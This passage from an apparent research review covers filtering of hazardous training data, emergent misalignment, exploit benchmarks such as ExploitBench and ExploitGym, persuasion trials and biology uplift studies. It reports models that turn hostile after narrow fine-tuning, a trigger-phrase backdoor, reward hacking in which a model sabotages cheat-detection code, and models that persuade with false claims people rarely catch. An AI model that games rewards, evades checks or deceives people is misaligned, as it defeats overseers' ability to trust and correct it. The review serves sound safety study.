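Chen and colleagues also found that a classifier's score on their trial set poorly predicts how well it filters training data. The classifier that best recognised harmful documents in the trial set needed too much computation to run on everything, so they used it only to recheck documents flagged by a less demanding classifier. The model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on the test of hazardous knowledge than a model trained on unfiltered data. They suspect this is because real training documents differ from the artificial ones in the trial set. They left the effects of retraining and of information in the prompt to future work.

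Filtering can also remove parts of a document. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens about medicine, which they used as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, did only as well on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. When they filtered whole documents instead, the fraction was about 1/30. By this measure, both kinds of filtering became more effective as model size increased.

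However, larger models also needed proportionally less retraining to recover the filtered capability. Filtering was still more resistant to retraining than the unlearning method Rathi and Radford compared it with. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) doubt that filters will remain adequate for larger models. They warn that labelling is expensive and that larger models learn more from each example, so even a little mislabelled text could be enough to teach them what the filter was meant to remove. If one token in a thousand is hazardous and a filter catches 99% of those, a training set of 500 billion tokens would still contain five million hazardous ones.

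The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences, excluded viruses known to infect humans from its training data. According to Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, other researchers later fine-tuned it on such viruses and gave it a modest version of an ability the exclusion was meant to prevent. But *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) points out that nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have done without the filtering, so the case can't show how much protection the filter had given.

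To make recovery harder, Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered out medical text and also periodically trained the model during pre-training to become worse at predicting it. At a billion parameters, an attacker then needed more than 20 times as much medical text to restore the knowledge as after filtering alone. However, *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) disputes that missing information alone explains slow recovery in the models that O'Brien and colleagues trained.

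Other groups prefer to keep hazardous knowledge in the model and control access to it. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) train a model so that this knowledge collects in separate modules, which the developer can switch on for trusted users. This avoids training two models, but someone must still decide in advance which knowledge is hazardous.

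### Working out what the filter removed

A training data filter can fail to keep an ability out of a model because small pieces of the relevant text survive. Rathi and Radford recall that OpenAI trained GPT-2 on English documents, some of which contained short French phrases, and users could get basic French out of the model. The filter judged whole documents by their main language, so it let these phrases through.

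The problem is harder if no document contains the fact but many contain hints. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested this. In one experiment, a model was fine-tuned on distances between well-known cities and a city identified only by a code name. When later prompted without any distances, the model could still say that the city was Paris and answer other questions about it. In other experiments, models trained only on the results of coin tosses could say whether a coin was biased, and models trained on the inputs and outputs of an unknown mathematical function could sometimes write down its definition.

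Treutlein and colleagues rightly present this as a possible obstacle to censoring training data. But their results don't undermine those of O'Brien and colleagues, whose filtered models could draw on plenty of general biology but still scored at chance on the stricter test. The model in the Paris experiment had already learned a great deal about Paris and only had to connect a new name to it, using many consistent hints. Reconstructing a laboratory method from ordinary biology, by contrast, would mean working out many unfamiliar steps, some of which people learn only by practice. Treutlein and colleagues also found the inference unreliable, especially in smaller models and for complicated patterns.

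That unreliability is only partly reassuring, because GPT-4 did better than the weaker GPT-3.5 in these experiments, and later models may infer more from the same hints. The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained performed well below the best models of their size, so they are a poor test of how much a strong model could infer. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists two open questions: whether unsafe abilities can arise from harmless data that has passed a filter, and how this changes with scale.

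O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering suits knowledge that is precise and comes from a small share of documents. Hacking looks like a bad candidate because it shares many skills with debugging. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* gives offensive hacking and defensive security as an example of abilities that may be too closely connected for filtering to separate.

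### Narrow training that changes general behaviour

Filtering training data works less well on propensities. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two research groups that filtered out toxic and other harmful text, then trained their models to behave safely. Some of these models were easier to provoke into bad behaviour than models trained on unfiltered data. A model doesn't need precise facts to be abusive or to try to help with a harmful request, which may be why removing documents doesn't prevent these behaviours.

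Propensities can also change in ways that the training data doesn't suggest. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, on 6,000 examples of programming help in which the answer contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. On a set of eight open questions about other subjects, about a fifth of the fine-tuned model's answers were hostile or malicious, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

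For comparison, the researchers trained another copy of the model on the same flawed code, but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class. That copy did not become hostile. The flawed code alone wasn't enough to produce the effect, which also depended on the model giving insecure code to someone who hadn't asked for it.

This is evidence about propensity, not new capability. GPT-4o could already write a villain's speech on request, and the fine-tuning changed how often it produced such things without being asked. The result is still relevant because a developer who read all 6,000 examples would have found nothing about enslaving humans. In another experiment, the training examples contained flawed code only when the request included a trigger phrase, and the model then gave hostile answers almost only when a prompt contained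 that phrase. A tester who didn't know the phrase would probably have judged the model safe.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, using bad medical advice and other narrow subjects, in models as small as half a billion parameters. Researchers at OpenAI partly explained it. They found that a pattern of internal activity, which they associated with morally dubious characters in the pre-training text, became stronger in affected models. They could increase or reduce the bad behaviour by adjusting this pattern. A few hundred good examples were enough to restore normal answers in one of their models.

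*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic that came closer to ordinary development. The researchers first gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on tasks from the company's real training process that it could pass by cheating. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same time it began to behave badly in unrelated tests, even sabotaging code meant to detect cheating. When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable on these tasks, the model still cheated, but the wider bad behaviour mostly disappeared. The experiment shows that the effect can happen in realistic training, but not how often it does, because the researchers supplied the cheating methods and picked tasks with known weaknesses.

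### From small models to frontier models

Small models seem to be more useful for learning how something happens than for predicting when it will happen. Emergent misalignment appeared in tiny models and in a leading commercial one, though at different rates. Filtering reduced the targeted knowledge in models with 61 million to 6.9 billion parameters, but the size of the effect varied with scale and method. A figure such as seven thousand therefore can't be assumed to apply to a frontier model.

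The evidence on luck is harder to apply to frontier models. For any one skill that Zhao and colleagues studied, larger models were usually more likely to learn it, so a model the size of today's best would probably learn long addition from almost any random seed. Chance may still affect whether it learns harder skills, but no one has trained a frontier model hundreds of times to check. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work in which scores on unfamiliar kinds of problems varied between runs even for larger models. A developer that trains a frontier model once can test that model directly, but it has less reason to assume that a second model trained the same way would have the same abilities.

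None of the experiments on seeds, attention or filtering included the long reinforcement learning in post-training that now produces much of a leading model's skill. This could matter most for filtering, because a model might learn a filtered skill by trial and error if a program can score its attempts, as one can for breaking into a test computer. Laboratory work usually has no such automatic scorer, so filtered laboratory knowledge may be harder to learn this way.

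## Capability tests: cyber-offence

An attempt to break into a computer either works or fails, and a program can usually tell which. That makes hacking one of the easier dangerous abilities to test and to train by reinforcement learning. Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, could find security flaws, or vulnerabilities, in widely used software. It could also write exploits, which are programs or inputs that use a flaw to make software do something its owner forbids. Anthropic gave access only to selected partners, who were to use the model to secure their own systems.

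On the same day, Anthropic published the post *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. According to *Claude Mythos cybersecurity capabilities* (2026), which quotes the post, Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model to have these skills, and they followed from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. If that is right, a leading model gained a hazardous ability that nobody was aiming for. There is good evidence about how strong the ability was, but much less about where it came from.

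### Marking an exploit in stages

In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026) object that earlier benchmarks counted a crash as a successful attack, although making a program crash is much easier than taking control of it. Their benchmark uses 41 since-repaired flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The model gets the vulnerable source code, a description of the flaw and the official fix, so it doesn't have to find the flaw itself. It then has 300 turns, each with some reasoning and one action, to get as far as it can. V8's usual defences stay on, including a sandbox that confines the damage from a flaw to one region of memory.

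A grading program checks for 16 abilities, grouped into five stages. To show that it can read protected memory, for example, an exploit must return a random number that the grader has just hidden there. It must do this in three rounds with different numbers, so a model can't earn credit by claiming success or repeating an old answer. For some of the models, the table gives the number of flaws, out of 41, on which the model reached each stage in at least one of three attempts.

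| Model | Reached the faulty code | Triggered the fault | Gained some control inside the sandbox | Gained some control outside it | Ran code of its choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If Lee and Brumley had marked only the last column, every model except Mythos Preview would have scored zero, and Opus 4.7 would have looked no better than Haiku 4.5. The earlier columns show that several models were already reaching the sandbox. The jump is still abrupt with those columns included, because Opus 4.7 never escaped the sandbox and Mythos Preview did so on 21 flaws. A developer who had seen only Opus 4.7's results would have known which barrier came next but not how soon a model would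 cross it.

Results also depended on how the researchers ran the models. In a second version of the test, the software running the model reminded it to submit partial work or to keep going if it stopped early. With these reminders, Mythos Preview ran its own code on 16 flaws instead of 18. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, by Cheng, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), combines the two versions and reports 21. If all three counts come from the same runs, the model succeeded on 13 flaws in both versions, on five only without reminders and on three only with them. If it had failed six attempts at one of those three, three in each version, the failures would have looked like good evidence that it couldn't develop the exploit, but a single success on a later attempt would have shown that it could.

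With the reminders, GPT-5.5 gained some control inside the sandbox on 22 flaws instead of 13, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's count fell from 16 to eight, partly because more of its runs ended in technical failures. GPT-5.5 did run its own code on one flaw when Lee and Brumley ran the model with OpenAI's software. These differences are all much smaller than the gap between Mythos Preview and the other models. Mythos Preview also cost much more, averaging $204 per attempt compared with $51 for GPT-5.5 and $30 for Opus 4.7, so giving each model the same number of turns did not equalise spending.

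Anthropic had used a simpler form of staged marking in its own test on an old version of the Firefox browser. A model scored 0 for no progress, 0.5 for partial control and 1 for running its own code. It had 250 attempts, five for each of 50 groups of known crashes, and the browser's sandbox was off. *How scary is Claude Mythos* gives success rates in Firefox of 72% for Mythos Preview and 1% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic explains in the system card, the technical report it published with Mythos Preview, that nearly every success relied on the same two flaws, so the 72% rate does not mean that the model could exploit most of the flaws it was given. Mythos Preview used four flaws in all, and Opus 4.6 used one.

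A smaller model, Sonnet 4.6, did better when Anthropic took those two flaws out of the test. Based on a few transcripts, Anthropic's researchers suspect that Sonnet had recognised the two as the most promising but couldn't exploit them, and that removing them led it to spend more effort on flaws it could exploit. Removing the best targets from a test can therefore raise a model's score, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean a lack of ability.

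### Complete exploits

The other new benchmark, *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), is larger and gives no partial credit. It contains 898 real vulnerabilities: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The model gets an input that triggers the flaw and has two hours to turn it into a working exploit. To prove that the exploit works, the model must retrieve a secret that it could reach only by running code without permission. A second AI system then reads the record of the attempt and checks that the model used the flaw it was given.

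With the standard defences switched off, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks, GPT-5.5 on 120, GPT-5.4 on 54 and Opus 4.6 on 15. Mythos Preview's 157 successes are 17% of all tasks, but nobody knows how many are possible. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that the benchmark's makers privately estimated that 60–70% are, which would put Mythos Preview's success rate on possible tasks at about 27%.

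Mythos Preview retrieved the secret on 69 further tasks by using a flaw other than the one it was given, and GPT-5.5 did so on 90. Usually the model found a more useful flaw near the given one. Less often, it rejected the given flaw as useless and searched for another. Wang and colleagues exclude these successes from the main score to keep the comparison fair, which makes sense for a benchmark, although a real attacker could use any flaw that worked.

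The standard defences stopped most of the exploits. When Wang and colleagues reran each model's successful tasks with defences on, Mythos Preview succeeded again on 45 of 157, GPT-5.5 on 21 of 120 and Opus 4.6 on none. In V8, Mythos Preview succeeded on 17 of ExploitGym's 185 tasks (9%) with defences on, and on 18 of ExploitBench's 41 (44%). The model and engine were the same, but ExploitBench selected flaws that attackers were likely to be able to use, supplied the official fix and allowed three attempts. A percentage from either benchmark is therefore a poor guide to how often the model would succeed against a browser chosen at random.

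Opus 4.7 solved seven tasks, fewer than the older Opus 4.6, and the transcripts show that it often gave up early after concluding that the flaw could not be exploited. Its lower score may therefore reflect a difference in persistence as much as in skill. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks on safety grounds even though the researchers had arranged for its filters to be off. With OpenAI's normal filters on and the ordinary prompt, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an exploit on any task. The same model can therefore score 120 or zero depending on the test setup, and only the higher score is evidence of its capability.

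The comparison between Mythos Preview and its rivals is imperfect for two reasons. Wang and colleagues report that Mythos Preview had an extra file of instructions, whereas Cheng and colleagues write that all models had identical prompts. Anthropic also ran the tests of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 itself, with a Claude model as the only judge, while two different systems judged the other models' results. In a check against human experts on 58 attempts, the Claude judge made two mistakes, both times crediting an exploit that used the wrong flaw. Errors at that rate are far too rare to explain the gap between 157 and 15. They matter more for the gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which did better on the Linux kernel, with 22 successes to 12.

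### Simulated networks

An exploit is only one part of an attack on an organisation. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated company networks, where the model starts with access to one machine and must reach a final target. The main test in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the test, succeeding in three of ten attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

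Mythos Preview could not finish a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. It got stuck in the ordinary computer network before it reached the industrial equipment. AISI then received a newer version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished the first simulation in six of ten attempts, up from three, and Cooling Tower in three of ten. With so few attempts, the improvement on the first simulation could be luck, but even one completion of Cooling Tower shows that the newer version can finish it. AISI's first report had therefore gone out of date even though Anthropic had not released a model under a new name.

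Neither network had anyone defending it, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access to them, but that the results don't show whether it could attack well-defended ones. In another outside test, described by Anthropic, the model found no new way out of a properly configured sandbox with up-to-date software. However, AISI stopped each attempt after 100 million tokens, while the model was still making progress.

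### Tests that became too easy

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that no public exploit benchmark was hard enough to measure Mythos Preview when Anthropic announced it. The model solved all 35 puzzles that Anthropic ran from Cybench, a widely used set of hacking challenges, in all ten trials. A perfect score gives only a lower limit on ability. Anthropic's researchers instead had the model search real software for unknown flaws and write exploits for them. This test is more realistic, but its results are hard to turn into a number that others can compare. ExploitBench and ExploitGym appeared in May, after the partners had received the model, so the staged scores that would have shown earlier models approaching the sandbox came too late to serve as a warning.

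AISI had the same trouble with its collection of shorter tasks. Only six would take a human expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even though AISI allows just 2.5 million tokens per task. Without a low limit, the models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate their ability. The results are comparable over time but understate what a well-funded user could achieve.

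Tests that are too easy also confused the public argument about the model. Some people pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several benchmarks and concluded that Anthropic had exaggerated. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that scores on some of those benchmarks were close to the maximum, where a large difference in skill may produce only a small difference in score. Other results came from an early version of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the one Anthropic's partners received. When Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, including the newer and harder ones, Mythos Preview was clearly ahead of GPT-5.5 and well above the earlier trend.

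Claude Mythos 5 followed in June 2026, and Anthropic described it as only modestly better at security tasks. On a benchmark by the company Irregular that requires a model to carry out a whole attack, Epoch AI lists success rates of 36.7% for Mythos 5, 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Opus 4.8, a less specialised-looking product.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

In nearly all of these tests, the model starts with a known flaw, and Epoch AI is much less sure that Mythos Preview was a major advance at finding new ones. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on record exceeded the 2025 level by 142% in April 2026 and by 262% in May. But Anthropic had promised its partners up to $100 million in free use of its models, and people who suddenly spend far more on looking for flaws will find more of them with almost any competent tool.

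The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, had already searched its code with several AI tools before Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier models had already found what Mythos Preview could have found. That seems likely for curl, but results from code that so many people and tools have already searched are a poor guide to ordinary software. Epoch AI also cites the company AISLE's claim that small, freely available models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. This is weaker evidence than it first appears, because recognising a known flaw is easier than finding it in a large program.

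A fair test would give old and new models the same code and the same budget and count the real flaws each found. Anthropic's benchmark of smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer digital money, comes a little closer because the model has to find the flaw as well as exploit it. Cheng and colleagues used 12 contracts whose flaws became public only after the models' training data ended, so the models couldn't have memorised the answers. With eight tries at each contract, Mythos Preview was the only model to exploit all 12, and it stole $35 million in simulation. The next best model stole about $20 million. Twelve contracts are too few to settle the question, and the dollar totals depend heavily on one or two contracts that held a lot of money.

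### Where the skill came from

Anthropic's explanation is plausible, since debugging and exploitation share many skills. Some outside observers, who have no inside information, suspect that Anthropic used reinforcement learning directly on security tasks. Such training would be fairly easy to set up. It requires vulnerable programs, a safe place to run them and an automatic way to check whether an attack succeeded, which is roughly what ExploitGym consists of. A company that tests its models for hacking ability already has much of this equipment and could use the test scores as rewards. These observers also point out that Mythos Preview improved a great deal on security tasks, a fair amount on programming and less in most other areas, and that a large gain in one area usually comes from training aimed at that area.

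The uneven pattern is weaker evidence of direct training than it seems, because all-or-nothing scoring magnifies small gains on long tasks. Opus 4.6 succeeded on 15 of 898 ExploitGym tasks, and Mythos Preview succeeded on 157. If each exploit took 20 equally difficult steps, an increase in the success rate per step from 81.5% to 91.7% would explain that difference. A general improvement of that size could multiply the number of complete exploits by ten while adding much less to scores on shorter tasks. Direct training could produce the same rise, so this calculation only removes a reason to prefer that explanation.

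Both explanations can also be partly right. "Not explicitly trained" might mean that Anthropic trained the model on no security tasks, or only that nobody set out to make it good at exploits. Secondhand accounts of the April post conflict on this. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* says that Anthropic didn't train the model on security-related tasks, a stronger claim than the quoted passage makes. T3-CIDERS (2026), a blog at Old Dominion University, describes the models in the April post as having been "honed to excel" at such tasks. The cyber section of the system card covers tests and safeguards, but not what the training tasks were.

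In *From Code Completion to Zero-Day Hunter*, uberdavid offers a third possibility and calls it informed speculation. Reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks may have rewarded the model for noticing the task designers' assumptions and getting round them, which is close to what an attacker does. Models do learn to cheat on programming tasks in this way, but nobody has shown that this gives them the technical skill to write an exploit.

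Anthropic could settle much of this by publishing a list of its training environments and how much time the model spent in each. Testing copies of the model saved before and after each stage of training would give better evidence, because it would show when the security scores rose. The most direct experiment would be to repeat the post-training without any security tasks and compare the two models. This would be expensive, and one run of each kind might not be enough, because chance affects what a network learns.

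Outsiders can't do any of these things without the saved copies and the training data. They can test the finished model, but high scores would fit all three explanations. If Anthropic had trained the model on particular kinds of security task, it might do worse on others, but only someone who knew the training tasks could tell which those were. Another group could train an openly available model directly on security tasks and see whether it became as good. Success would show that direct training is enough to produce the skill, but not that Anthropic had used it.

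### If Anthropic did train for it

If Anthropic trained Mythos Preview directly for cyber-offence, the model is a poor example of an unintended ability. Still, nobody would have programmed the ability, because the developers would have specified only a result, such as retrieving a secret from a protected machine, and not a method. Anthropic would have expected the ability to appear but would still have needed tests to find out how strong it was.

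If the skill came from direct training on security tasks, a developer could prevent it by leaving those tasks out, and an inspector could learn a lot from the training plan. If it came from better programming and reasoning, leaving out security tasks would not be enough, and every company that builds a strong programming model should expect it to be a capable attacker too. Scores on ordinary programming tasks would then be a useful early warning.

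Neither explanation gives much reason to expect the skill to stay with one company. If it comes from direct training, other developers could copy the method, perhaps with smaller models than Mythos Preview. If it comes from general ability, other developers will reach it as their models improve. Cheng and colleagues, who hold the second view, predicted in May 2026 that models at this level would be widely available within six to twelve months.

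## Trials with people: persuasion and biological-weapons knowledge

A program can check whether an exploit retrieved a secret, but not whether an argument changed somebody's mind or whether a beginner could follow a model's advice in a laboratory. Those results depend on the person as well as the model. To measure what the model adds, researchers need to compare volunteers who use it with similar people who don't.

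### How a trial estimates uplift

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends testing three conditions: people with ordinary tools such as search engines, the model alone, and people with the model. The uplift ratio is people's performance with the model divided by their performance without it. If 10% of volunteers complete a task using a search engine and 20% complete it when they also have the model, the ratio is 2. Testing the model alone shows whether people improved on its answers or just passed them on.

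In a randomised trial, researchers assign volunteers to groups by chance. The groups then have about the same mix of skill and motivation, so a large difference in results probably comes from the model. The comparison group should have the tools people would otherwise use, because almost any textbook would produce uplift compared with having no tools. Researchers also choose the main outcome, or endpoint, in advance. If they measured 20 outcomes and reported the best one, they would often find an effect that was only due to chance.

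Small trials leave a lot of uncertainty. If ten volunteers all fail at a task, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%, since at that rate ten people would all fail about one time in twenty. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that overlooking a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. They want trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would matter. They also warn against treating "no significant difference" as evidence of safety. To show safety, researchers need an equivalence test, which checks whether the uplift is below a limit they set beforehand.

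Researchers can't ask volunteers to build a weapon or defraud someone, so they use a harmless task that needs similar skills. They usually have to rely on judgement to decide how well results on that task predict results on the dangerous one.

### What makes a model persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with one of 19 models that had been told which side to argue, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers measured the model's persuasive effect as the difference in average agreement between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

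The table separates the contributions of scale, post-training and prompting.

| Change | Gain in persuasive effect (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Ten times the pre-training computation, with the same post-training | 1.8 |
| OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of its August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| Open models: sending the reply that a second model rates most persuasive | 2.3 |
| Developers' own finished models: the same method | 0.6 |
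| Open models: training on earlier successful conversations | 0.3 (could be chance) |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, instead of only to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the participant | 0.4 |

The first figure comes from open models that the researchers trained for conversation in the same way. Among models with their developers' own post-training, size had no reliable effect. The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be the same size, so a forecast based on size would have predicted no change between them. OpenAI doesn't disclose enough about its post-training for outsiders to tell which change made the newer version more persuasive, or whether anyone intended it.

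For the method in the third row, the researchers trained a second model to predict how far a reply would shift the participant's opinion. The persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies each time, and the participant saw the one predicted to shift their opinion most. This raised the effect of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. A group with little money could therefore use a model that runs on a laptop and get much of the persuasive ability of a leading model.

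Prompts based on theories of persuasion did worse than the request for facts. A plain instruction to be persuasive also worked better than two of them, one about appealing to people's moral values and one imitating the long, sympathetic conversations of some political canvassers. Models were generally most persuasive when they made many checkable claims, though those claims were not always true. The newer GPT-4o made accurate claims 78% of the time with other prompts but only 62% when told to use facts and evidence.

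### Models against debaters and fundraisers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared how well models and skilled people persuade others. Participants had 18,978 text conversations without being told whether their partner was human. In three of the four experiments, participants discussed UK policy, and the researchers compared their change in opinion with that of people who had chatted with a model about something non-political.

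| Human persuaders | Average shift they caused (points) | Models' lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 of the best performers in a tournament of 1,154 online workers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Every debater had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned for eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed what the model would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. They trailed the models in the same experiment by 6.0 points before the coaching and by 4.1 points afterwards.

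The models' lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers made the models write as briefly and slowly as a person. Without those limits, a model replied in under a second with 294 words on average, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. The limits also cut checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. The models' advantage therefore seems to come mostly from how much information they can supply, which fits the 2025 results. The setting also favoured the models, because people couldn't paste in prepared text or start typing before their partner had replied. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that people might do better in speech or face to face.

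In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. After the conversation, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a non-political chat, the model raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. The model's effect was more than three times as large, but this ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The 14.7-pence difference is more reliable, with a range of 11.3 to 18.1 pence.

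Most of these effects faded. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the models' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

### Argument and manipulation

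Persuasion by argument gives people reasons they can weigh for themselves, while manipulation bypasses their judgement, for example by deceiving them, hiding the speaker's purpose or exploiting fear or loneliness. Both studies mainly tested argument, so they provide only indirect evidence about manipulation.

The 2025 experiments included one direct test of deception, in which researchers prompted a large Llama model to use made-up information. The model was no more persuasive than when prompted to use facts. But its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so the test can't show how persuasive a model would be if it made many more false claims. The finding that personal information adds little to persuasion is also limited to single conversations about politics. A companion chatbot that has talked with someone for months may have far more information about that person's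 weaknesses.

The 2026 experiments give more reason for concern about deception. Participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false (correlation 0.05). False claims were also about as closely associated with persuasion as true ones. A person or model that tried to deceive would therefore have run little risk of being caught, at least in a short conversation with a stranger.

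Neither study tested whether models can pressure people into acting against their own interests, and an ethics committee would be unlikely to allow a realistic test. Giving a few pence to a children's charity is very different from handing over savings to a fraudster. The researchers told every model to persuade, so the studies measured how well models can persuade rather than how likely they are to try without being told.

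### Written tests of virology

Researchers can quickly test a model's knowledge of biology with written questions, without a laboratory. The best-known test, the Virology Capabilities Test from the non-profit SecureBio, covers how to solve problems that arise in experiments. Chan and colleagues report that in 2025 the leading model got 43.8% of the questions right, compared with 22.1% for virologists answering in their own areas of expertise. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, reports that OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of the experts. By May 2026, the latest models were scoring between 55% and 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

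All-or-nothing marking exaggerates the gap between these scores, as exact marking does with long sums. Each question offers four to ten statements, and an answer is correct only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. If a question has six statements and errors are independent, someone who judges each statement correctly 78% of the time gets about 22% of the questions right, and someone who does so 87% of the time gets about 43%. The best model of 2025 may therefore have been only moderately better than the virologists at judging individual statements, even though its score was twice as high.

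The test also covers only part of what a weapon-maker would need. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developers of the Beam model, treats its result as a measure of knowledge rather than of the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish. A high score therefore can't show that a person could use the knowledge.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested people as well as models, though still on written and computer-based tasks. Across eight sets of questions and problems, novices with access to models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. Earlier studies had found much smaller gains. In an OpenAI study of 100 people, described by Chan and colleagues,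 GPT-4 improved biological threat plans slightly at most, and the improvement could have been chance. The studies used different tasks, but their results are consistent with models having become more useful for written work between 2024 and 2025.

Few people took part. Ten did the written and multiple-choice work, alternating between tasks with and without models, and 47 others with technical backgrounds did the programming and longer design problems. Models working alone often scored higher than novices using them, probably because the novices didn't know how to get the best answers from the models or when to accept them.

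### Novices in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of practical laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to have access to the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the developers' safety filters off, and 76 to have the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked on five tasks that together represent the main stages of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques or gave them instructions for the experiments. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

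The main endpoint was completing the three core tasks. Four people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five who had only the internet (6.6%). The uplift ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. That interval is compatible with a fairly large benefit from models, and it doesn't show that they made people worse at the tasks.

The trial was less sensitive than planned because so few people succeeded. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to finish. Only 6.6% of the internet group did, and at that rate the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a rise to about 12%. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold rise as an example of the smallest uplift worth detecting. For novices using the models of mid-2025, the trial is good evidence against an effect that large, but it can't rule out a doubling.

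Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that people with models were about 1.42 times as likely to complete a typical task, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability that the effect was positive at 85.5%. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished the sequence, so it deserves less weight than the planned endpoint. Still, the group with models had the higher success rate in four of the five tasks and was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. The models seem to have helped people start and make progress more than finish.

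### Why high test scores didn't mean more success in the laboratory

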